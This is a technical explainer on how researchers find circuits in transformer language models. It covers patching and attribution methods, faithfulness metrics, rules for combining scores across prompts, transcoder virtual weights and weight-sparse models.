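# Universal and input-specific circuits in transformer models: how they are found and how their sensitivity to inputs is measured

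## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts, sometimes with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour of the network or responds to one concept. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Most of the work is on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. These models take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. Circuit researchers hope that only a small part of a model matters for any one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

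Researchers find a circuit by running the model on example prompts, changing its internal values and seeing how its answer changes. The set of parts they find therefore depends on the prompts. Some parts appear whatever the examples are, while others appear only with certain wordings, and it is often hard to tell whether the model is using a different mechanism or the method is noisy.

### The transformer as a graph

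A transformer works in layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the picture that circuit research still uses. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each head and MLP block reads from it and adds its own output to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's update as

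$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the output of that layer's heads and $f^{l}$ the output of its MLP block.

Because components only add to the stream, the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier writer. The model is therefore a graph whose nodes are the components (heads and MLP blocks), with an edge from each writer to every later reader. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads that is the field's usual test subject. The count is high because each head reads the stream through three separate inputs (its query, key and value), each of which counts as a reader. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is still a small model.

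Heads and MLP blocks are a coarse choice of node. A finer graph can use the individual neurons inside an MLP block, or learned sparse features, which are directions in the model's activations that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns to identify. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally represents one concept. Wu and Barez point out that the second network often reconstructs the original activations poorly, so a circuit of features may partly describe the reconstruction rather than the original model. The graph can also treat a head at the fifth token and the same head at the ninth as two nodes, or the method can decide once for all positions whether each edge belongs to the circuit, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does. Two studies of the same model can therefore report circuits of different sizes just because they define the graph differently.

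### Indirect object identification

The standard exercise is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The paper used prompts generated from 15 templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills with random names, places and objects.

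The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. GPT-2 small's average difference over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric to probabilities because equal increases to both names' logits cancel out, and because logits respond almost linearly to components' outputs. However, the metric can't distinguish an intervention that raises the right name's logit from one that only lowers the wrong name's.

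The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John") carry that information to the end of the sentence, where they make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

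Finding such a circuit requires comparing the model's runs on two prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a minimally altered version that calls for a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right completion. Hanna and colleagues instead change it to a third name, "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The comparison can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. It misses a component that registers "the next word is a name", because that component does the same thing in both runs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, and they fix one for every clean prompt.

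### From activation patching to edge scores

Activation patching is the basic experiment. For a single head it runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite that head's output with the saved value. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an untouched clean run. A large drop means the head carried something the answer needed.
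4. Repeat for every other head and MLP block.

Patching a part's value from the corrupted run into the clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour breaks without the part's normal value. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether restoring that part alone brings the behaviour back. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still makes this distinction.

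The two tests can give different circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, while restoring either one alone has no effect. If either one is enough, corrupting A has no effect because B is still intact, so A can look dispensable under patching even if it matters a great deal in the intact model. The second case occurs in practice. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying.

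The same experiment works on edges. One changes what a single reader $v$ receives from a single writer $u$, and leaves what $u$ sends to everyone else alone. The resulting change in the metric is the edge's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}(u \to v) = M\big(x \mid z_u \leftarrow z'_u \text{ on } u \to v\big) - M(x)$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $x$ is the clean prompt, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the writer's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Researchers usually average this quantity over many prompt pairs, which is the simplest of several ways to combine results across prompts.

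Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for each edge, so most studies estimate it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the difference $z'_u - z_u$ by the slope of the metric with respect to the reader's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The estimate is rough. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP uses the slope only at the clean prompt, so if the metric happens to be flat there, an edge gets a score near zero even when corrupting it would change the answer.

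Hanna and colleagues repaired this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the slope at $m$ points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one:

$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The two prompts can be blended because their embeddings are vectors. Five steps were enough in their tests. The formula gives the edge's attribution score, an estimate of how much the edge affects the answer. A second stage builds a circuit from these scores, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring edges, or by working back from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects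 to the circuit so far.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a slower method called ACDC, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, ACDC substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how far the model's output distribution moves. If the change is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the edge and tests the next one on the remaining graph.

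EAP-IG is the current default. Mueller and colleagues found it the best method on average, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend it to users of their library. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits cut to the size of ACDC's recover 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the main comparison in *MIB* leaves out ACDC and scores each method over a range of circuit sizes. Still, the low accuracy is a serious reason to doubt that a very small EAP-IG circuit captures the model's mechanism.

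Averaging can also hide an edge's effect on individual samples. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which covers a community competition built on *MIB*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of a task, where the edge helps, and negative on others, where it hurts. The average score of such an edge may be close to zero.

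### Ablation and faithfulness

Once there is a candidate circuit, the obvious test is to disable everything else. Ablation means replacing a part's activation with a value that lacks the relevant information, and the variants differ in where that value comes from:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another prompt drawn at random.
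- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on the matched corrupted prompt, as in the patching above.
- Optimal ablation uses whatever constant does the least damage to the model's output.

Li and Janson propose the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They argue that ablation deletes information, as intended, but may also feed later components a misleading or abnormal value, which they call spoofing. This second effect is large on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation there comes from the inserted zero rather than the lost information.

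Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. The usual normalised form is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is now the circuit's score on the metric, $b$ the full model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ its score on corrupted ones. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, and the circuit reaches 2.9. Its faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8.

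The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the corrupted prompts swap the two names, the full model scores about −3.5 on them, and a useless circuit that rates "Mary" and "John" equally likely gets 3.5 / 7.0 = 0.5. The ratio is also erratic on single prompts where $b$ and $b'$ are close. It depends on the ablation method too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in procedure often shift the score significantly. Mueller and colleagues report that counterfactual ablation finds better circuits than mean or optimal ablation, but they acknowledge that this is partly because their benchmark also grades circuits with counterfactual ablation.

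A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that the 26 heads in the IOI circuit achieve 87% of the full model's logit difference, using mean ablation and subtracting no baseline. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. The full model had other ways of doing the task, so a second faithful circuit with different parts is possible.

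### Comparing two circuits

The common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for disjoint ones. If one circuit has 10 edges, another has 8, and they share 6, the union has 12 edges and the index is 0.5. A difference in size lowers the index even when one circuit contains the other. For example, if all 10 edges of one circuit are among the 40 edges of another, the index is 0.25.

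Overlap is a poor guide to whether one circuit can perform another's task. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a word's category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). The two had a Jaccard index of 0.58 over their nodes. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetrical, so it cannot show this difference. It also counts every edge equally, although some, such as the one from the input embedding to the first MLP block, are often indispensable.

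### Three meanings of "universal"

A circuit is universal if its parts recur across the contexts tested, so the meaning of "universal" depends on those contexts. Researchers use the word for three claims.

The weakest claim is that the same parts recur across prompts for one task or concept. A set of templates can't establish even this. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day") between the two halves of the IOI prompt, and GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which they had not done on the prompts used to find the circuit.

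A different claim is that the same parts recur across tasks in one model. In the tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared in GPT-2 small, components (nodes) recurred far more than the connections between them (edges). The Jaccard index over nodes was at least about 0.25 for every pair of tasks, while the index over edges was only 0.05 to 0.15 for most unrelated pairs.

The third is that the same parts recur across separately trained models. Here "the same" means doing the same job, because the ninth head of the ninth layer in one model has no natural counterpart in another. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found, as in the small model, a few heads that directly drive the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

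Rai and colleagues define universality by the second and third claims together, which makes the two easy to confuse. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A head may appear on every IOI prompt but serve no other task. Another may appear in every task and do routine work unrelated to how the model picks "Mary". Neither fact is evidence about what a different training run would have produced. Conversely, two models could share an algorithm for IOI even if each stops using it when the wording changes.

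## Combining many prompts into one circuit

Attribution patching gives every edge a separate score on every prompt. To get a single circuit for a task, researchers have to decide which edges to include based on their scores across all the prompts. They use several rules for this, and different rules can produce different circuits from the same scores.

### The combination rules

Let $s_i(e)$ be the attribution score of edge $e$ on prompt $i$, $n$ the number of prompts, and $\theta$ the threshold a score must reach for the edge to count as present. The formulas work equally well for heads, neurons or features. The most common rule averages the signed scores and keeps an edge if the average is far enough from zero:

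$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(e)\right| \ge \theta$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) selects features this way. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, averages the scores of heads and MLP blocks over 500 prompt pairs, ranks these components by absolute score, and adds them to the circuit in that order until it reaches 85% faithfulness. The study repeats the procedure five times on fresh samples of data, which checks whether the average is stable. Scores for individual prompts can still differ from a stable average.

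Signed averaging keeps edges that push the answer in a consistent direction, along with edges that have a very large effect on a few prompts. It loses edges whose helpful and harmful effects cancel. To avoid that loss, one can take the absolute value of each score before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|s_i(e)\right| \ge \theta$$

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a component's true contribution by the signed average over prompts, but estimate it by the average magnitude to make cancellation between positive and negative scores less likely. The average magnitude is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed average, so at the same threshold it keeps everything the signed average keeps and possibly more. However, noise no longer cancels either. If an edge's scores scatter randomly around zero, adding prompts shrinks its signed average, while its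 average magnitude settles at the typical size of the scatter. Averaging magnitudes also discards whether the edge helps or hurts.

A different approach is to find a circuit for each prompt and let the prompts vote. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define the consensus circuit as

$$S_P = \left\{ e : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{e \in C_i\} \ge P \right\}$$

Here $C_i$ is the circuit found from prompt $i$ alone, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the part belongs to that circuit and 0 otherwise. $S_P$ contains the parts that appear in at least a fraction $P$ of the per-prompt circuits. Li and Subramani apply the formula to components and to single neurons, with 1,000 prompts per task and values of $P$ from 50% to 100%.

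Voting ignores how large a score is once it has passed the cut-off, so a prompt with unusually large scores has no extra influence. Li and Subramani set the cut-off by rank, so each per-prompt circuit consists of the top $K$% of parts on that prompt. This gives prompts with different score scales equal weight, but when the model needs only a few parts on a prompt, the rest of that prompt's circuit is made up of weak ones. The consensus circuit $S_P$ can also be larger than the per-prompt circuits. If each of those has $k$ parts, $S_P$ can have up to $k/P$ parts, or $2k$ at $P = 50\%$.

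At $P = 100\%$ the vote becomes a strict intersection:

$$S_{100\%} = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

With a fixed threshold, this is the same as requiring an edge's smallest magnitude over all the prompts to reach $\theta$. Intersection keeps only what is present every time and discards an edge that falls short on a single prompt. Adding prompts can only shrink the result. Suppose a part has a 99% chance of appearing in each per-prompt circuit, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving an intersection over 100 prompts is 37%, and over 1,000 prompts it is about 0.004%. The sizes of two intersections are therefore hard to compare unless they cover similar numbers of prompts. (The share of each per-prompt circuit that survives at different values of $P$ comes up later, with the separation of task-specific parts from shared machinery.)

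Only averaging is marginalisation in the sense of probability theory. Marginalising over a variable means summing over its values, weighted by their probabilities. If context $c$ occurs with probability $p(c)$, the marginal score of edge $e$ is $\sum_c p(c)\, s(e \mid c)$, and the average over a random sample of prompts estimates it. The result depends on the mix of prompts, so doubling the share of one template changes the average even if the model behaves as before.

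Intersection has no such weights. It requires an edge to be present in every context, so a wording that makes up 0.1% of the prompts can exclude an edge as easily as one that makes up half of them. A vote combines the two ideas by estimating a marginal probability from the share of prompts on which an edge appears, then applying a cut-off to decide whether to keep the edge. "Marginalisation over contexts" can also mean, more loosely, removing whatever varies between prompts, which includes the intersections used to find concept circuits.

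### Four edges, four answers

The rules can give very different results. In this example, an edge counts as present on a prompt if its absolute score is at least 0.3, and the same threshold applies to both averages.

| Edge | Scores on four prompts | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Present on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| b | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 100% |
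| c | 0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 100% |
| d | 1.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 25% |

The signed mean keeps a, b and d. A 50% vote keeps a, b and c. Intersection keeps b and c, and the mean magnitude keeps all four.

The signed mean drops c because its positive and negative effects cancel to zero, even though c has the largest average magnitude of the four edges. The signed mean also keeps d because of a single outlier, and ranks it above b, the only edge with the same effect on every prompt.

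The circuit from the 50% vote mixes subgroups of prompts. Suppose the first two prompts name the recipient of the drink first and the last two name the recipient second. The vote then includes edge a in the circuit for all four prompts, although the model uses it for only one word order. It also includes edge c without showing that the edge's effect reverses between the two orders. Intersection misses this reversal too, because c is present on every prompt and intersection considers only whether an edge is present, not the sign of its effect.

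Intersection removes a, which scores 0.9 on half of the prompts. If a belongs to a mechanism that the model uses only for some wordings, intersection loses that mechanism. The vote may also lose a mechanism by removing d, which has a high score on only one prompt. That score may be a fluke, or the prompt may be the only example of a rare kind that the model handles differently. A researcher can't tell which from the combined scores and would have to look at the prompt and test others like it.

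Here, the mean magnitude keeps every edge that matters on some prompt, but the resulting circuit is hard to interpret because it doesn't show on which prompts each edge matters or in which direction.

Edges like c are common enough to matter. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry to the competition built on *MIB*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data. In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others. The figure was 6.5% for a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. Each score covers a whole sample of prompts, so the signs on single prompts probably disagree more often.

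Nikankin and colleagues respond by filtering out edges with an uncertain sign. They bootstrap the data by drawing ten datasets of the original size from it with replacement, and compute each edge's score on every one. They keep an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its mean score lies entirely to one side of a threshold. This interval is about three times too narrow, because they divide the standard deviation across the resampled datasets by the square root of ten, when that standard deviation already estimates the score's standard error. As a result, some edges with an uncertain sign will get through.

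The filter beat the baseline in all six combinations of model and task in the validation data on one of the benchmark's two measures, which rewards circuits for containing helpful edges. It did worse in four of the six on the other, which measures how closely the circuit tracks the full model. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the distance from the full model rose from 0.041 to 0.097. A likely reason is that the full model uses some of the edges that the filter removes. If so, the inconsistent signs of those edges' scores partly reflect how the model works and are not just noise.

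*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating the features that carry a particular fact, offers a compromise between averaging and intersection. It keeps the fact fixed, varies the phrasing, and divides each feature's score on a prompt by that prompt's median. It then drops the features that move in different directions on different prompts and pools the remaining scores with a power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi_i^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

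where $\Phi_i$ is the feature's (non-negative) score on prompt $i$. An exponent $\rho$ of 1 gives the ordinary mean. *Circuit-Diff* reports the result for $\rho = 1/2$, which favours features that recur across phrasings, and for $\rho = 2$, which favours features that move strongly on any one phrasing. Without the median step, edge d in the example would get 0.11 with the lower exponent and 0.90 with the higher one, while b would get 0.40 with both. Reporting the two side by side reveals a difference between b and d that the ordinary mean hides. The test for consistent direction would remove c before the pooling.

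### Averaging over token positions

The score $s_i(e)$ is usually already a combination. An edge has a separate effect at each token of the prompt, and most automatic methods add these effects up:

$$s_i(e) = \sum_t s_i(e, t)$$

The researcher thus also sums an edge's scores over token positions, without dividing by the number of tokens. This causes the same problems. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another totals zero. An edge with a small effect at every token can outrank one with a large effect at the single token that matters.

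In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For cancellation, they ranked edges by the sum of absolute scores over positions, then by the absolute value of the summed signed scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Rankings made by the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. For the overrating of edges with many small effects, they compared ranking by the sum of absolute scores with ranking by the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the same rule on different subsets of the data.

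Cancellation looks milder in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Across five models, summing signed EAP-IG scores over positions preserved 87–93% of the total absolute score, so 7–13% cancelled. The two results are compatible because a modest loss in the total can still reorder the edges near the top of the ranking, where Haklay and colleagues looked. The tasks also differ. In this paper's tasks, 64–74% of the total was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which leaves less to cancel elsewhere.

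Haklay and colleagues avoid the summation with position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which treats the same component at two tokens as two separate nodes and adds edges between tokens through the attention heads. A head at token $t$ reads a key and a value from each earlier token and compares the keys with its own query. To score one of these connections, PEAP replaces a single key, value or query with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and estimates the effect on the metric as EAP does.

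The first test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. Position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones and had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every token even if it matters at only one. But this difference also makes the method useful in practice, because the circuit specifies where each edge matters.

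Keeping token positions separate makes it difficult to combine prompts of different lengths, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. When all prompts come from one template, the positions match, so Marks and colleagues average each position separately across prompts. For other data, they sum over positions before averaging.

Haklay and colleagues instead divide each prompt into labelled spans, which they call a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span "Subject". For an edge $e$ between components at two spans, they add up the scores of the matching token-level edges and average the result over prompts:

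$$g(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \;\sum_{e' \in f_i(e)} s_i(e')$$

where $f_i(e)$ is the set of edges in prompt $i$ that connect those components at tokens inside the two spans. The inner sum is still signed, so scores can cancel within a span, and the choice of spans determines how much position information survives.

A language model can write the schema and apply it. Haklay and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliable enough at this to use, but not GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B. Claude's schemas improved when it also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer. On the war prompts, it then separated the last two digits of the start year from the first two, as the human-designed schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. Circuits from schemas written with the list were about as faithful as circuits from human-designed schemas, and slightly more faithful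 on indirect object identification in Llama-3-8B. The human schema for that task came from work on GPT-2 small and may not suit the larger model.

Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-agnostic ones on all the tasks tested. Faithfulness here is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer matches the full model's. But the method requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, so two prompts that express the same thing in different orders can't contribute to the same circuit.

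### Reading connections from the weights

All of these rules start from runs on particular prompts. A model's weights are the same for every input, so a connection read directly from them would need no combination rule. The main obstacle to reading connections this way is that MLP blocks are nonlinear, so the effect of a feature before a block on a feature after it depends on the rest of the input.

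In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example of what patching on a single prompt can miss. Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. This doesn't tell us whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active without it. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer, but doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one of them.

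Their solution is to replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to reproduce the block's output from its input while using only a few features at a time. Each feature $u$ has an encoder vector $r_u$, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector $d_u$, which it adds to the stream when active. The contribution of an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $v$ at the same token is then

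$$\underbrace{a_u(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_u \cdot r_v)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the activation of $u$ on input $x$. The fixed term describes the connection in general, and the activation gives its importance on this particular prompt. If the fixed term is 0.5, the contribution is 1 when $u$ has an activation of 2 and zero when $u$ is inactive.

The same idea lets a researcher interpret some features without running any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in GPT-2 small's first layer by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames.

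The separation is clean only for paths that stay at one token. When a contribution passes through an attention head, it also depends on how strongly the head attends from one token to another, which varies with the input. As with sparse autoencoders, the result also depends on how well the transcoders approximate the original model.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend the approach to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to all later ones. The fixed connection between two features, which they call a virtual weight, adds up everything $u$ writes before $v$ reads:

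$$V_{uv} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_u^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot r_v$$

with $\ell$ running over the layers from $u$ up to the one before $v$. In principle these global weights form a single circuit diagram for all inputs. In practice they suffer from interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and two unrelated features can have a large virtual weight by accident. If they are never active on the same text, the weight has no effect on what the model does. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes names of games and found that many of its strongest connections led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

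They correct for this by bringing data back in. The simpler correction multiplies the virtual weight by the average activation of the source feature, counting only the cases where the target is active. Their preferred version also gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active:

$$V_{uv} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_u\, a_v]}{\mathbb{E}[a_v]}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. If the two features are never active together, the product is zero, which removes the connection. After this correction, far more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

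Because the correction averages over prompts, the connection is no longer independent of them, and the result depends on the text used for the average. Ameisen and colleagues note that many tiny virtual weights become strong connections after the correction just because the features are often active together. The correction also handles inhibition poorly, because when one feature switches another off, the target's activation is zero and those cases add nothing to the average.

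Another remedy is to narrow the range of inputs. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable, linking features for the numbers being added to features for their sum. This gave a general circuit for addition, but prompts again determined which features it included.

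*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines interference in a one-layer transformer small enough to measure directly. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the model's output promotes "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight worsens any prediction it affects. Other large weights were useful, so size alone doesn't reliably show whether a weight is useful or harmful.

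They then ranked virtual weights by their effect on the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. The remaining 30% is still around 100 million virtual weights, because writing out every connection separately had expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million of them. Nearly half of a random sample of the virtual weights reduced the loss on average. Removing interference therefore won't turn the weights into a small circuit that covers all inputs, at least with these features as the units. Turner and colleagues think choosing better units is more promising.

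### Consensus over analysis settings

Ameisen and colleagues mostly study attribution graphs, which show how the active features influence one another on a single prompt. A full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it, and the pruning threshold strongly affects what remains. For one prompt about an acronym, the pruned graph had 236 nodes at their loosest reported threshold and 27 at the strictest.

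Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, deals with this by pruning the same graph under several settings and counting how often each edge survives. The formula has the same form as the one for $S_P$, but the count runs over $B$ settings instead of $n$ prompts:

$$\text{stability}(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{e \in E_b\}$$

where $E_b$ is the set of edges left under setting $b$. Edges that survive every setting form the core. Parekh treats edges that survive at least half of them as possible alternative pathways and the rest as noise.

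Parekh varies two pruning thresholds in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many of the edges between them and another does the reverse. If the settings only ran from loose to strict, each pruned graph would contain the next, so their intersection would just be the strictest graph and the consensus would add nothing.

On short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. To test whether the core affects the output, Parekh copied its nodes' activations from one prompt into another with a different answer. This shifted the output towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes in the union.

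The core's advantage in the graph itself is less clear. With nine settings, the core carried more of the total edge weight than a random selection of the same size from the union on 37 of 50 Gemma prompts, but with five settings it did so on only 20. An edge's stability also partly reflects its size, because pruning removes weak influences first. With 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one.

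Researchers can also combine scores from different attribution methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025), another entry to the 2025 competition, tried the mean, a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum of several methods' scores, and the plain mean worked best.

Finding an edge across settings or methods is not evidence that it appears across prompts. In the four-edge example, edge d stays in the circuit for its one prompt at any threshold up to 1.8, so it would look very stable in an analysis of that prompt alone, but it is absent from the circuits for the other three. Edge b is present on all four prompts at a threshold of 0.3, but raising the threshold to 0.45 removes it from all of them.

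## Finding concept circuits by intersecting over contexts

Intersection also works on activations, without attribution scores. A neuron that is active in every program containing a for loop, whatever else the program contains, may be responding to the loop. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) applies this idea to 106 Python concepts in one small model. The method starts from a list of concepts instead of a task, so it doesn't need corrupted prompts or a measure of the model's answer.

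The result is a set of neurons for each concept, with no edges between the neurons. Wilam calls these sets universal circuits. They are universal only in the weakest of the three senses, because the contexts are prompts for one concept in one model.

### A model trained with few connections

The model comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Many neurons in ordinary networks are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread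 a concept over many channels.

After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also applied a milder limit to activations. Wherever a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, a function called AbsTopK usually keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero.

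On 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the smallest adequate circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

Wilam describes the sparsity differently, as MLP blocks designed to output zeros for most neurons on any input. That fits the activation limit but leaves out the sparsity of the weights, the main feature of these models. The limit, AbsTopK, sets a value to zero whenever enough other values are larger, so a neuron can be inactive just because its value was not in the top quarter. Conversely, a channel with a large bias (a constant that the block adds on every input) could be in the top quarter on every prompt.

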